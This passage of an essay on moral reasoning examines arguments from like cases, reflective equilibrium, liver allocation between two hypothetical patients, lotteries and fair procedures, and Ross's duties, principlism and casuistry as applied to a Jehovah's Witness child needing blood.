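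The vegetarian needs a different starting point with the Micronesian. Ho suspects that people can make a great deal of progress from a handful of basic beliefs, such as that, all else being equal, one shouldn't choose the course of action that causes more suffering. A Micronesian may well agree, but starting from this belief changes what she can prove. With it, she can object to pork from farms where pigs suffer but not yet to killing a pig painlessly after a good life.

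### Leveraging a sturdy norm

DeGrazia thinks that good ethical arguments in general work by "leveraging a sturdy norm". The norm is something the audience confidently believes, such as a principle, a goal or a judgment about a particular case. The arguer adds a new idea or fact that leads the audience from the norm to a conclusion they didn't expect. In an argument by parity, the norm is the agreed verdict on one case, and the new idea is that case's similarity to the disputed one.

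Sometimes the new element is purely factual. In 1989 Steffie Woolhandler and David Himmelstein started from two widely shared goals, giving everyone access to health care and limiting what it costs. They used data from the United States and Canada to argue that the United States could cover everybody without increasing its health budget. A reader who shared both goals could dispute only the data. DeGrazia notes that *JAMA*, a relatively conservative journal, published the article despite the article's left-wing politics.

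Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion relies on imaginary cases. In the best known, you have been kidnapped and connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson expects readers to agree that you may disconnect yourself. In another, seeds that grow into people drift through the air, and one gets into your house and takes root in the furniture, even though you fitted a screen before opening the window. Again, you may remove it. Thomson argues that many or most abortions are relevantly similar to these cases, so they are permissible even if the foetus is a person.

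The kidnapping resembles a pregnancy from rape, and the seed resembles one from failed contraception. Neither resembles the couple's situation, because they planned the pregnancy. The story would fit if you had volunteered to support the violinist and asked to leave after a month. Some people will say that you may still go, since the kidneys are yours, and others will feel that you have taken on a responsibility. The partner can therefore use Thomson's method to resist her conclusion.

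The woman might do better with a real case. In *McFall v. Shimp* (1978), a man with a fatal bone marrow disease asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin donate marrow. The cousin had taken a first compatibility test and then refused to continue. The judge called his refusal "morally indefensible" but wouldn't order him to donate. If the couple both agree with the judge, they agree that in this case it is wrong for a person to refuse to use his body to save a life, but nobody may force him to do it. That would support leaving the decision to the woman, even if her partner thinks she is making the wrong one. He could still object that the cousin only withheld help, whereas an abortion kills.

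Peter Singer's argument about famine relief starts from the principle that we should prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally important. He supports this with the example of a child drowning in a pond, whom you could rescue with no loss beyond muddy clothes. Most of his readers can afford to give money that would save people from starving, so he concludes that they have a duty to give it. DeGrazia observes that conventional morality treats such gifts as optional.

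A reader may answer that many other people could help the starving, whereas only she can help the child. Singer responds by putting other people around the pond, all doing nothing. It seems she must still wade in, so the presence of others can't excuse her from giving. In any argument by parity, when someone proposes that a difference matters, it is useful to add that difference to the case both sides agree on and see whether the verdict changes.

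But Singer's readers can also reject his principle because of what it implies. After the first donation the principle applies again, and it keeps applying until giving more would mean sacrificing something morally important. Someone who finds this absurd may decide that she was wrong to accept the principle, which seemed plausible only while she was thinking about the pond case.

DeGrazia considers the equivalent reply to Thomson, from someone who says abortion and disconnecting the violinist are both wrong. He would answer that a duty to stay connected is intuitively implausible. Most people will agree with him, but a person who sincerely thinks you must stay connected has a consistent view, and learns from this answer only that other people don't share it.

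### Which differences matter

Any two cases differ in some way, so an argument from like cases depends on which differences are relevant. Some defenders of traditional marriage distinguish infertile couples from same-sex couples by saying that a man and a woman form the kind of union that produces children, even if a particular couple can't have any. Their opponents reply that the kind of union is irrelevant if the couple themselves can't have children. Both sides know the facts about infertile couples, but they still disagree about what marriage is for, which was largely the original dispute.

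The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons makes relevance even harder to judge. Holism is the view that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example from ordinary belief. If something looks red to you, you normally have a reason to think it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue.

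Moral reasons seem to vary in the same way. The fact that something is illegal usually counts against doing it, but it can count in favour if you are protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. It is considerate to wipe the sweat from someone's brow, but this is no reason to do it for a torturer at work. A promise may fail to give you a reason if you made it under duress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the absence of duress is a condition that allows the promise to be a reason, not a further reason to keep it. The woman could use this distinction to say that she did make a commitment, but it stopped giving her a reason once her circumstances changed.

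If Dancy is right, it is a mistake to argue that because a feature mattered in one case, it must matter in another. We can conclude only that it might, and then check. Someone who argues by parity doesn't quite make this mistake, because they claim that two cases are alike in every relevant respect, not just that they share one feature. But holism makes that claim hard to establish. Someone who has ruled out all the obvious differences between the violinist and the foetus may have missed one that changes how the other features count. For instance, the foetus is the woman's own offspring, while the violinist is a stranger.

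People who judge two similar cases differently can't always say why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views about what we may demand of them: a principle that separates the cases, just a reason, or only the claim that there must be some relevant difference, even if they have no idea what it is. If that claim is enough, no argument by parity would oblige anyone to change their mind. Ho can demand a reason from an opponent of same-sex marriage, because that person wants to restrict other people, but not from the man who eats pork, unless the pig matters morally.

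### Reflective equilibrium

Once an argument by parity has exposed a conflict among someone's beliefs, she has to decide which belief to change. The best-known account of how to decide is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls popularised in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). She begins with her considered judgments and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, and she continues until they agree.

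As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a judgment counts as considered if you made it when you were reasonably well informed, were not frightened or upset, and didn't stand to gain from the answer. In the narrow form of reflective equilibrium, you make only small changes to the judgments you began with. In the wide form, which Rawls preferred, you also examine rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. You may end up abandoning convictions you were sure of at the start.

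Nobody could examine everything that this requires. DeGrazia recommends thinking locally, by looking for the "ripple effects" of a possible answer on closely related beliefs. For example, he asks whether a just society would let students take on crippling debt. Allowing it fits his belief that people should generally keep their promises, including promises to repay loans. But it conflicts with his beliefs that a wealthy society should treat education as a social investment and that university admission should depend on merit. He suspects, without having consulted all his beliefs, that preventing such debt would fit them better overall.

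The textbook that Ho criticises for its long list of theories gives similar advice, which he rejects for two reasons. First, if two of your beliefs conflict, coherence requires you to reject at least one but doesn't determine which. Second, a preference for coherence is itself a value, so a coherent answer is right only if you already assume that coherence is what matters.

The complaint about values is weak. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so anyone who cares about having true beliefs has a reason to avoid contradictions, whatever else she values. The other complaint is correct about bare consistency, but reflective equilibrium requires more. DeGrazia understands coherence to include plausibility, fit with the evidence and support from arguments, among other things. The county officials who stopped issuing marriage licences were consistent, but most of them presumably believed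 that marriage is good for couples and their children. Their new policy fits badly with that belief, so coherence gives them a reason to look for another way to be consistent.

Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that different people can reach different reflective equilibria, as can one person at different times. T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who disagree find where their reasoning diverged. They may have started with different judgments, considered different principles, or made different revisions, and at each point they can ask whose decision was better. This is sensible advice, but it may help them locate their disagreement without resolving it. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, contends that reflective equilibrium probably doesn't lead people to converge.

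The moral beliefs people share may also be less consistent than these methods suggest. Brand Ballard (2003), in *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium*, points out that biomedical ethicists often assume that common morality is largely consistent, and explores what would follow if it isn't. Ethicists who apply reflective equilibrium properly might then have to accept more revision than they expect. If common morality is inconsistent, two people could share many moral beliefs and still argue by parity for opposite conclusions.

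### Is Ho's position stable?

By the end of his article, Ho accepts that all reasoning involves adjusting competing beliefs to each other "in a sort of reflective equilibrium". He admits that an argument by parity can't force an opponent to move closer rather than further away, and compares this with David Hume's problem that we can't justify rationality without using reason. So he relies on a method he criticised earlier for failing to select an answer.

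Ho could say that he objected to coherence only as a complete answer, and has since added the default principle to it. But it isn't clear what place the default principle has in a reflective equilibrium. In Scanlon's account, no judgment or principle can be exempted from the process by being justified in advance on some other basis. If the default principle is open to revision, a traditionalist may give it up because it fits badly with his other convictions, and still argue by giving reasons. If it isn't open to revision, Ho needs an independent argument for it, and his nine-step derivation isn't strong enough.

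His position would be stable if he treated the default principle as one of DeGrazia's sturdy norms, which most people accept and can use to persuade each other. He would have to stop claiming that it binds everyone who agrees to argue. He would also still need to explain which belief should give way when two beliefs conflict.

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a process called moral consistency reasoning, in which people compare their responses to particular cases without necessarily formulating any principle. They count two responses to similar cases as inconsistent when the responses would lead to incompatible actions if the cases were the same.

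A true story from the Second World War illustrates arguing from like cases. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed snow-blind at a family's door. The family began to nurse him, but the mother reluctantly concluded that they had to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder the whole family if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. The thought of anyone surrendering Marius repelled her, and neither she nor the others could see a relevant difference between him and Jan. They decided to do everything they could to save Jan.

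On Campbell and Kumar's account, people first respond to each case quickly and emotionally. They then notice that they have responded differently to cases that seem alike, and this makes them uncomfortable. They can relieve the discomfort by revising the response that seems harder to defend, or by looking for a difference that would justify keeping both. If they think they have found one, they test it on another case, as Singer did by adding bystanders to the pond.

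Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, argue that this kind of reasoning can change people's attitudes to gay rights, eating meat and giving to charity. If so, the arguments about infertile couples, dogs and drowning children may change people's minds as well as expose contradictions. People often feel much more strongly about one case than the other, and they tend to keep the stronger response and revise the weaker one.

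That explains how people choose between conflicting beliefs, but Ho has already warned that "psychological ease is no guide of morality or rationality". The mother could have replied, just as consistently, that a family in Oslo would have to give up Marius too, but she rejected this because she loved her son. Rawls's conditions don't clearly favour her final judgment either, because although she was frightened when she decided to surrender Jan, she was hardly impartial when she thought about Marius.

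Strong responses can also be unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents Campbell and Kumar's account as an optimistic reaction to evidence that our thinking about imaginary cases is easily confused. The order in which people hear the cases can affect what they say about them, and this is true of professional philosophers too. The man who eats pork might give up a different belief if the vegetarian asked him about pigs first.

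The family's change of mind may also have depended on seeing Jan as one of their own. He was a young Norwegian, like Marius. A German deserter at the same door would have been in just as much danger, but the mother might have found it easier to think of a difference between him and Marius.

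## Conflicts in which both sides make the same kind of claim

When two patients need the same liver, the default principle doesn't settle who should get it. If nobody has a compelling reason against either patient receiving it, the principle permits both to have it, though only one can. Ho says that in such cases "we must evaluate the relative merits of both of their positions", but he doesn't say how. An argument by parity won't help much, because it requires treating like patients alike, which is impossible with only one liver.

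Many public disputes have this form. A council may have enough money for a library or a swimming pool but not both. A school has to pick one language to teach in, and two groups of users may want the same AI system to behave in incompatible ways. Parker (2025), in *Moral craft*, imagines the parents of a very premature baby, Layla, who has a brain haemorrhage and depends on a ventilator. Her father, Stefan, believes that all life is sacred and wants to continue treatment. Her mother, Marina, thinks it would be more humane to let her die. Each parent wants a particular decision about their child, rather than to be left alone.

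Other disputes are harder to classify. In another of Parker's examples, Rachel wants a genetic test for breast cancer risk, but her identical twin, Michelle, doesn't want to know her own risk, and a test on either twin would also show the other's. On Ho's definitions this dispute is asymmetric, because Michelle wants Rachel not to take the test. But Michelle also wants something for herself, which is not to know her risk, and Rachel's test would endanger that. Parker says that the health systems he knows would give Rachel the test, as the default principle recommends, but that the ethical difficulty would remain.

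### Two patients and one liver

Suppose that Helen, who is 62, and Omar, who is 45, are both a good match for a donated liver. The figures are imaginary.

| | Helen | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within three months without a transplant | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of surviving the first year with a transplant | 75% | 90% |
| Expected years of life without a transplant | 1 | 4 |
| Expected years of life with a transplant | 7 | 14 |
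| Years gained | 6 | 10 |
| Time on the waiting list | 3 months | 12 months |

Urgency favours Helen, who is six times as likely as Omar to die within three months. Total benefit and waiting time favour Omar, who would gain four more years than Helen and has waited longer.

Winning on two of three criteria is not a good reason to give Omar the liver, since one can always add another criterion. *Balancing Outcome vs. Urgency in Modern Liver Transplantation*, for example, reconciles urgency with good outcomes by multiplying a patient's chance of surviving a year with a transplant by the risk of dying within three months without one. Helen scores 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 and Omar scores 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Counting the years gained also takes account of both urgency and outcomes, but it favors Omar. Most of his advantage comes after the first year, which the formula ignores.

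Countries disagree about this as well. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that most rank patients by urgency, often with the MELD score, which uses three blood measurements to predict who will die waiting. After Germany adopted the score in 2006, the average score at transplant rose from 25 to 34, according to *Benefit in liver transplantation*. Patients with scores above 30 do worse after the operation, and overall survival after transplants fell. Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has allocated livers from brain-dead donors through a national list ranked by the years of life each patient stands to gain. A German hospital would therefore probably choose Helen, and a British one Omar. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which ranking by years gained also reduced deaths on the waiting list, so helping the most urgent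 patients and gaining the most years of life may conflict less across a whole list than they do between Helen and Omar.

The two patients could agree on much. Both could grant that Helen's closeness to death counts in her favour and that Omar's prospect of a longer life counts in his. Both would object if the surgeon chose the richer patient, or her own cousin. They might even agree to ignore waiting time, which *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* calls "inherently flawed". Omar may have joined the list earlier only because his doctor referred him sooner.

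The reasons they share don't settle how many extra years for Omar would make up for Helen's greater risk of dying this spring. Helen could compare their case to an ambulance crew taking the most badly injured person first. Omar could reply that the crew will come back for the others, whereas he may never get another chance at a liver.

The strength of his reply depends on how soon another liver will come. If none does, giving this one to Omar produces 14 + 1 = 15 expected years of life between them, and giving it to Helen produces 7 + 4 = 11. But suppose a second suitable liver is certain to arrive in three months. If Helen gets the first liver, Omar has a 90% chance of being alive to receive the second, and the total is roughly 7 + (0.9 × 14) = 19.6 years. If Omar gets the first, Helen has only a 40% chance, and the total is roughly 14 + (0.4 × 7) = 16.8. Someone who cared only about total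 years of life should then choose Helen.

### Three kinds of deadlock

Helen and Omar may therefore be stuck partly because nobody knows the facts. Doctors can't be sure when the next liver will arrive or how long a particular patient will live with it. *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources* (Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson, 2025) discusses the public funding of drugs for rare diseases, where such ignorance is normal. Trials of these drugs tend to be small and short, and doctors often can't predict which patients will benefit before treating them.

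People can also know all the relevant facts and find that the reasons on each side balance exactly. If two patients have the same risk, the same prospects and the same wait, nothing favours either, and the hospital might as well toss a coin. Bond and colleagues think such ties occur between patients who need intensive care, but are unlikely between drugs, which differ in too many ways.

Helen and Omar are not tied in this way, as an argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang helps to show. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) imagines someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier than the other. If they were exactly equal, adding a dollop of cream to the pie should make it better than the sorbet. But she may still find neither tastier, which would mean the two weren't equal to begin with. Similarly, suppose a new drug would add three months to what Omar gains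 from a transplant. Anyone who couldn't choose between the patients before will probably still be unable to choose.

One possible explanation is that urgency and years of life are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. Chang points out that we can often compare things without a common unit. We know that a lifetime's achievement adds more to a person's life than a slice of pie, though no unit measures what each adds. Another possible explanation is that the options are incomparable, meaning that there is no truth about how they compare overall. Chang thinks that nobody could then choose between them rationally, whereas people do seem to choose rationally between careers, or places to live. She concludes that such options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

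Options that are on a par in Chang's sense usually differ a great deal, so her term is unrelated to Ho's arguments by parity.

Philosophers dispute whether "on a par" names a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Some think these comparisons are merely vague, and others think a choice between options on a par is no easier to justify than a choice between incomparable ones. A hospital doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on any of these views its reasons don't determine which patient to choose. It does need to know whether it is only missing facts, because more medical research may improve predictions of survival but won't establish how much urgency matters compared with years of life.

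Chang says that people facing hard choices about their own lives can create new reasons by making commitments. Someone torn between law and philosophy can commit herself to the financial security of a legal career, which gives her a new reason to become a lawyer. The idea is attractive when the choice is about her own life, but a surgeon who commits himself to Omar's future gives Helen no reason to accept the decision. Chang also says that a commitment needs no recognition from anyone else and that a person can undo it a moment later, which makes it a poor way to choose between two strangers.

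### Lotteries and compromise

If the reasons don't favour either patient, there may still be reasons to use a particular method of choosing. Bond and colleagues argue that a lottery is permissible when there is too little of something to go round and moral reasons don't determine who should get it. They think it becomes obligatory when fairness also requires an impartial choice. An official who just picks someone might unknowingly favour the patient who reminds her of her son. A lottery prevents this because it selects at random, so no reasons, good or bad, can influence the choice.

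They propose drawing lots only in some cases. Suppose twenty patients qualify for a drug and a clinic can afford to treat fifteen. If ten have clearly stronger claims, those ten should get the drug, and a lottery should decide which five of the other ten also get it.

Hospitals often treat people in order of arrival instead. Bond and colleagues doubt that this is as impartial as a lottery, because people with money, transport or childcare can reach the front of a queue sooner. Surveys nonetheless find that the public considers a queue fairer. A queue also has the clear advantage that someone who isn't treated this year moves forward, whereas someone who enters a new draw every year may never win. Even with a 50% chance each time, one patient in eight would lose three years running.

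Helen has a more basic objection to drawing lots with Omar. She thinks the reasons already favour her, so she sees a coin toss as a 50% chance of the wrong decision. Bond and colleagues foresee that the losing side in a drug lottery might appeal by arguing that the choice was never indeterminate. People therefore have to agree that they are deadlocked before they can agree to decide by chance, and Helen and Omar also disagree about whether they are deadlocked.

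Compromise is easier with budgets than with organs, since a council can build a smaller library and a smaller pool. When people can't divide the thing itself, they can sometimes compromise on the rule for allocating it. A transplant service could give some weight to urgency and some to benefit, or reserve a share of its livers for the most urgent patients. Each side can accept such a rule and still think its own would have been better. *In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks* considers wide reflective equilibrium as a possible model of compromise between health care institutions. This goes further than what people usually mean by compromise, because the institutions would end up with one set of beliefs.

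Layla's parents could agree to continue ventilation for a week and then reconsider, but eventually one of them must give way. Parker describes a proposal by Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu that would not require the doctors to agree. A family could go ahead with a treatment, or with limiting it, if this was lawful and at least one member of the team endorsed it after proper reflection. The proposal would help parents who agree with each other but face a divided team. It would not settle the disagreement between Marina and Stefan, since each might find a doctor who supported them.

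### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels is best known for a theory of justice in health, but he came to believe that any such theory is too general to settle real disputes over health care resources. According to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, he turned to the question of what would allow people who lose by a decision to accept the authority of those who made it. With James Sabin he developed "accountability for reasonableness", which sets four conditions:

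- **Publicity:** decision-makers publish the reasons for their decisions.
- **Relevance:** fair-minded people can recognise these reasons as relevant.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge a decision and have it changed.
- **Regulation:** somebody makes sure that the other conditions hold.

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* explains that fair-minded people seek to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other, much as supporters of public reason want citizens to do. The surgeon who favoured her cousin would fail the relevance condition, and Helen could appeal if the laboratory had mixed up her blood tests. But fair-minded people can recognise both urgency and benefit as relevant, so a transplant service could satisfy all four conditions by prioritising either.

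*Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* (Moosa, Maree and colleagues, 2016) describes a South African hospital that used this approach to ration dialysis. The hospital could support only 100 people on dialysis at a time (later 120), and took on patients in the hope of giving them a kidney transplant. Over 15 years under its earlier criteria, it had accepted 47% of patients and favoured those who were white, young, employed and married. For the new guidelines, it consulted patients, laypeople, lawyers and ethicists, among others. A committee then met every week and placed each patient in one of three categories. Between May 2008 and April 2015, it assessed 1,101 people.

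| Category | Patients | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1: aged 50 or under, with no other serious illness; dialysis guaranteed | 134 | 132 |
| 2: between the other two; dialysis if there was room | 527 | 142 |
| 3: over 60 or with severe other illness; palliative care | 440 | 2 |

The committee accepted about a quarter of the patients overall. For people in the middle category, acceptance depended a good deal on whether a place was free when they needed it, which is close to first come, first served.

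The committee accepted 31% of white patients, 27% of mixed-race patients and 21% of black patients, although only 75 of the patients were white. Moosa and colleagues found that race no longer affected these decisions once they adjusted for patients' other characteristics. However, the odds of acceptance were almost five times as high for employed patients as for unemployed patients, and married patients and those with more education had over three times the odds of others. Employment and education are correlated with race in South Africa, so the new procedure may have passed on some of the old unfairness through criteria that don't mention race.

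Some of the committee's reasons also may not meet the relevance condition. It refused 115 people mainly because they were not their family's breadwinner, and 34 mainly because they had no dependent children. A childless patient could well deny that having children has any bearing on whether she should live. The hospital did tell patients why it had refused them and discussed the possibility of a review. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the new process was "arguably" more equitable than the old one. They worked from the committee's records, so they can't say whether the people it refused accepted its authority, as Daniels hoped they would.

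Studies elsewhere suggest that the conditions appeal to people but are hard to meet. Byskov, Marchal and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in one district each of Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia. *The accountability for reasonableness approach to guide priority setting in health systems* reports that it fitted values people there already held. In some places it mainly made health managers more aware of fairness, and in others it brought more people into decisions. *Setting healthcare priorities in hospitals*, a review of earlier research, reports that the relevance condition was unmet in every study that judged hospitals by the four conditions. Politics, personal relationships and skill at persuasion also influenced decisions. Only four of twelve studies reported a formal way to appeal.

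### When people dispute the procedure

People who can't agree on an answer may not agree on a procedure either. *The ethical canary* raises this objection to accountability for reasonableness, and adds that it is unclear which reasons count as relevant. Critics also complain that the method disregards some kinds of reason, including religious ones. If Layla's hospital used the method, it might rule out Stefan's belief in the sanctity of life before he could argue for it.

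Supporters of fair procedures disagree about what fairness requires. Byskov and colleagues mention a proposal to add a fifth condition, empowerment, because differences in power can prevent people from meeting the other four. *What justifies public engagement in health financing decisions?* examines a demand that the public take part directly in decisions about health spending. The South African hospital tried to include community representatives on its committee, but they found the task daunting and didn't want to be responsible for life-or-death decisions. *Who decides who goes first?* argues that the choice of who sets the criteria can itself make a decision more or less fair. Helen and Omar could agree to let a committee decide about the liver and still disagree about who should sit on it.

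Moving to a procedure can still narrow a dispute. People who disagree strongly about who should govern usually accept an election's result, and patients may accept a transplant service's authority without thinking its rule is the best. Choosing the rule early also helps. Ten years before either of them falls ill, Helen and Omar don't know who will be sicker, so each has some reason to consider the rule from both positions. But Helen knows she is 17 years older and can predict that a rule based on years of life gained will probably work against her.

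They also share a reason to want some procedure, since a donated liver is usable for only hours. As with Ullmann-Margalit's presumptions, though, the need for a rule doesn't determine which rule they should have. Helen has agreed to settle the matter with reasons, which rules out bribing the surgeon but doesn't commit her to any particular way of ranking patients. If the service gives the liver to Omar, it can show her a published rule and the reasons for it, and find someone to hear her appeal before the operation starts.

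## Weighing principles and comparing cases

Helen and Omar agree that urgency and years of life both matter, but they disagree about how much each matters. Three well-known methods address this kind of problem and don't require people to share a single ethical theory. W. D. Ross weighs several basic duties against each other. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress start from four principles and make them more specific. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin compare the disputed case with clearer ones.

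Suppose Grace, who is six, has lost a lot of blood in a car crash. Her doctors expect her to die without a transfusion and to recover fully with one. Her parents are Jehovah's Witnesses, who believe the Bible forbids accepting blood. They love her and understand what the doctors have told them, but they refuse the transfusion.

Most people will think that the doctors should give Grace the blood, and courts in many countries would let them. A method that reaches this verdict may only reflect what we already believed, so a harder version of the case is also useful. In it, Grace has a curved spine, and an operation would spare her years of pain. There is a 2% chance that she will bleed so heavily that only a transfusion could save her. Her parents will consent to the operation if the surgeon promises not to give her blood.

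### Ross's duties

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross listed duties to keep promises and tell the truth, to make amends for wrongs, to return favours, to distribute things fairly, to help others, to improve oneself and to avoid harming anyone. Each is binding unless a weightier duty conflicts with it.

Allegri (2022), in *Conflicting Values and Moral Pluralism in Normative Ethics*, defends this approach with an eighteenth-century test in which two actions have exactly the same good and bad effects, but only one keeps an agreement. A utilitarian has to be indifferent between them, but most of us would say that the agreement should be kept. Grace's surgeon might face a similar choice. She could tell the parents that she is about to give blood, or wait until they leave the room and never mention it. Even if everyone were equally well off either way, the secrecy would count against the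 second option, so honesty seems to matter apart from its effects.

Ross's view is itself an ethical theory, and utilitarians reject it. But they can still accept his list of duties as a guide to what usually matters, so people can use the method without agreeing that the duties are basic.

Grace's doctors and parents would each name the duties at stake and then judge which is weightiest in the circumstances. After the crash, the doctors would point to their duty to save her. The parents might cite a duty to obey God, which isn't on Ross's list but which they could ask to add. Ross also thought that we still owe something to people when another duty outweighs our duty to them. For example, someone who breaks a promise in order to help a person in distress should try to make it up to whoever was relying on the promise. Doctors who overrule Grace's parents would likewise owe them something,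 such as telling them beforehand and using no more blood than she needs.

The usual objection is that Ross gives no rule for weighing duties. The lack of a rule hardly matters in the case of the crash, but it matters a good deal in the case of the operation. One surgeon might promise not to transfuse because the risk is small and the pain is certain. Another might refuse to promise because no surgeon should agree in advance to let a child die. Both can say they weighed the duties, and Ross offers no way to show that either weighed them badly.

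Allegri quotes the bioethicist Robert Veatch, who observed that nobody has ever successfully ranked a full set of principles so that people must completely satisfy the first before considering the second. If saving life always came first, doctors would have to overrule parents to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. A looser ranking by importance avoids this problem, but it doesn't determine whether the first principle outweighs the second and third together.

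Ross admitted that our judgments about particular cases are highly fallible, but he thought we have no better guide. Allegri goes further and welcomes some indeterminacy, because he thinks a moral theory shouldn't be a handbook that people apply mechanically. LibreTexts compares plural values to the fundamental forces in physics, which no single formula covers either. The comparison doesn't help much with weighing values, because physicists can measure different forces in the same unit and add them up.

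A better defence is that the rival theories also depend on judgment. A utilitarian has a rule for weighing, but applying it to Grace's operation would mean guessing how her parents' anguish compares with years of back pain. Ross's method may therefore be no worse than the alternatives for a person deciding alone, but telling two people who disagree to use their judgment doesn't help them settle the disagreement.

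Grace's parents can also object that they don't regard God's command as one consideration among several. Allegri rejects absolute prohibitions because, for any of them, we can imagine a situation extreme enough to justify breaking it. The parents could reply that they are in such a situation now and that the prohibition still holds. To join in the weighing, they would have to give up part of what they believe. But if the doctors accepted that the command was absolute, there would be nothing left to discuss.

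### Four principles

Beauchamp and Childress published the first edition of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. As Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, explains, their four principles are:

- **Respect for autonomy:** respecting the decisions of people who are able to decide for themselves.
- **Nonmaleficence:** not causing harm.
- **Beneficence:** providing benefits, and balancing them against risks and costs.
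- **Justice:** distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly.

Like Ross's duties, these principles can be outweighed. Beauchamp says he and Childress drew them from the "common morality", meaning the morality that all reasonable people share. He thinks people agree far more about common morality than about philosophical theories, so a Kantian and a utilitarian should both be able to work with the four principles.

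The principles are too abstract to settle much by themselves. Beauchamp therefore adopts specification, which the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed in 1990. It means adding detail to a principle until it gives practical guidance and no longer conflicts with the others. Beauchamp's example is a doctor who also does research. She owes her present patients the best care, and owes future patients the knowledge that might help them. A rule that doctors never use their own patients as research subjects could prevent a conflict between these duties. If it would block research that everybody has reason to want, a different rule could allow the research but require the doctor to tell her patients about both roles and any conflict of interest, a duty she didn't have before.

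Grace's parents might begin by appealing to respect for autonomy. That principle applies to an adult Witness who refuses blood for himself, because he can make his own decisions, but Grace is six and her parents are deciding for her. So the parents and doctors need a more specific rule about parental authority. One they could try is to follow the parents' decision about a young child's treatment unless it will probably lead to the child's death or serious, permanent harm.

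Under that rule, the doctors may give Grace blood after the crash. The rule also seems to let her parents insist on an operation without blood, since a 2% risk doesn't make death probable. But somebody else could specify the same principles differently, so the conflict between principles becomes a choice between rules. Another rule might say, for example, that parents may not expose a child to a serious risk of death that doctors could easily remove. The surgeon would then have to refuse to make the promise.

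Beauchamp judges such a choice by its coherence. A good specification supports, and is supported by, the other norms that have survived reflective equilibrium. Grace's parents and doctors could therefore compare each rule with what they think about other risks. They probably all agree that parents may let a child ride a pony, which could kill her, but may not drive her without a seat belt. The difference is partly that wearing a seat belt requires no sacrifice from the child. Her parents will say that a transfusion would require a great sacrifice, because it would break God's law, and her doctors won't count that as a sacrifice. Both sides could have coherent beliefs and still choose different rules.

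Beauchamp doesn't claim that specification always resolves a conflict. He also allows people to balance the principles, appeal to a further principle, or turn to a procedure or an authority. Hospitals that can't persuade parents often ask a judge to decide. The parents could accept the judge's authority and still think she decided wrongly.

### The charge that principles are only a checklist

In 1990, K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert made the best-known criticism of this approach, which they called "principlism". By Beauchamp's account, they argued that the principles are little more than headings for values, that no theory connects them, and that users therefore have no way to decide what to do when the principles conflict.

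The complaint about headings holds in Grace's case. Under "beneficence", her doctors would write that they must save her life, and her parents might write that they must protect her relationship with God. Filling in the same checklist would not bring them closer to agreement.

Beauchamp replies that he and Childress have insisted since their first edition that health care needs specific rules as well as general principles. He doubts that the rules Clouser and Gert prefer offer more guidance than specified principles, and he thinks no system of rules could anticipate every conflict. He also rejects their demand for a unified theory, though he calls it a reasonable request for further argument.

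Beauchamp has the better case on the need for a unified theory, at least where people disagree. A theory that ranked the principles would help Grace's parents and doctors only if they all accepted it, and the application model fails for the same reason. But he also concedes in his reply that the four principles settle little until someone has specified them. They are still useful as a checklist, because a team that works through them is less likely to forget to ask what Grace herself understands and fears.

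### Starting from a clear case

Casuists begin with cases instead. Jonsen and Toulmin, in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), hold that moral understanding lies mainly in recognising clear examples of, say, cruelty or kindness, which even a small child "knows at a glance". A casuist asks which of these examples a disputed case most resembles. Beauchamp likens this to the way judges use precedents. Over time, the comparisons produce maxims, which a casuist applies cautiously because new circumstances may change the verdict.

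An argument by parity has much the same form, but a casuist typically places the disputed case between several clear ones. Grace's doctors and parents might start with two clear cases. In the first, an adult Witness who understands the danger refuses blood for himself, and his doctors respect his decision. In the second, parents treat their daughter's diabetes with prayer and withhold her insulin, and the doctors intervene.

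After the crash, Grace's case resembles the adult's because the treatment is the same and the belief is just as sincere. It resembles the diabetic girl's because she is a child who has not chosen the belief for herself, and she will die of something doctors can easily treat. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), which was about a child selling religious magazines, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that parents may be free to make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. If everyone accepts that maxim, Grace's case is closer to the diabetic girl's.

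They could then change one detail at a time. If Grace were fifteen and could explain her faith well, she would be more like the adult. If she were having the spinal operation, her parents' refusal would be less like withholding insulin, because she would very probably survive. They may still disagree about the operation, but they will have a better idea of where their views differ.

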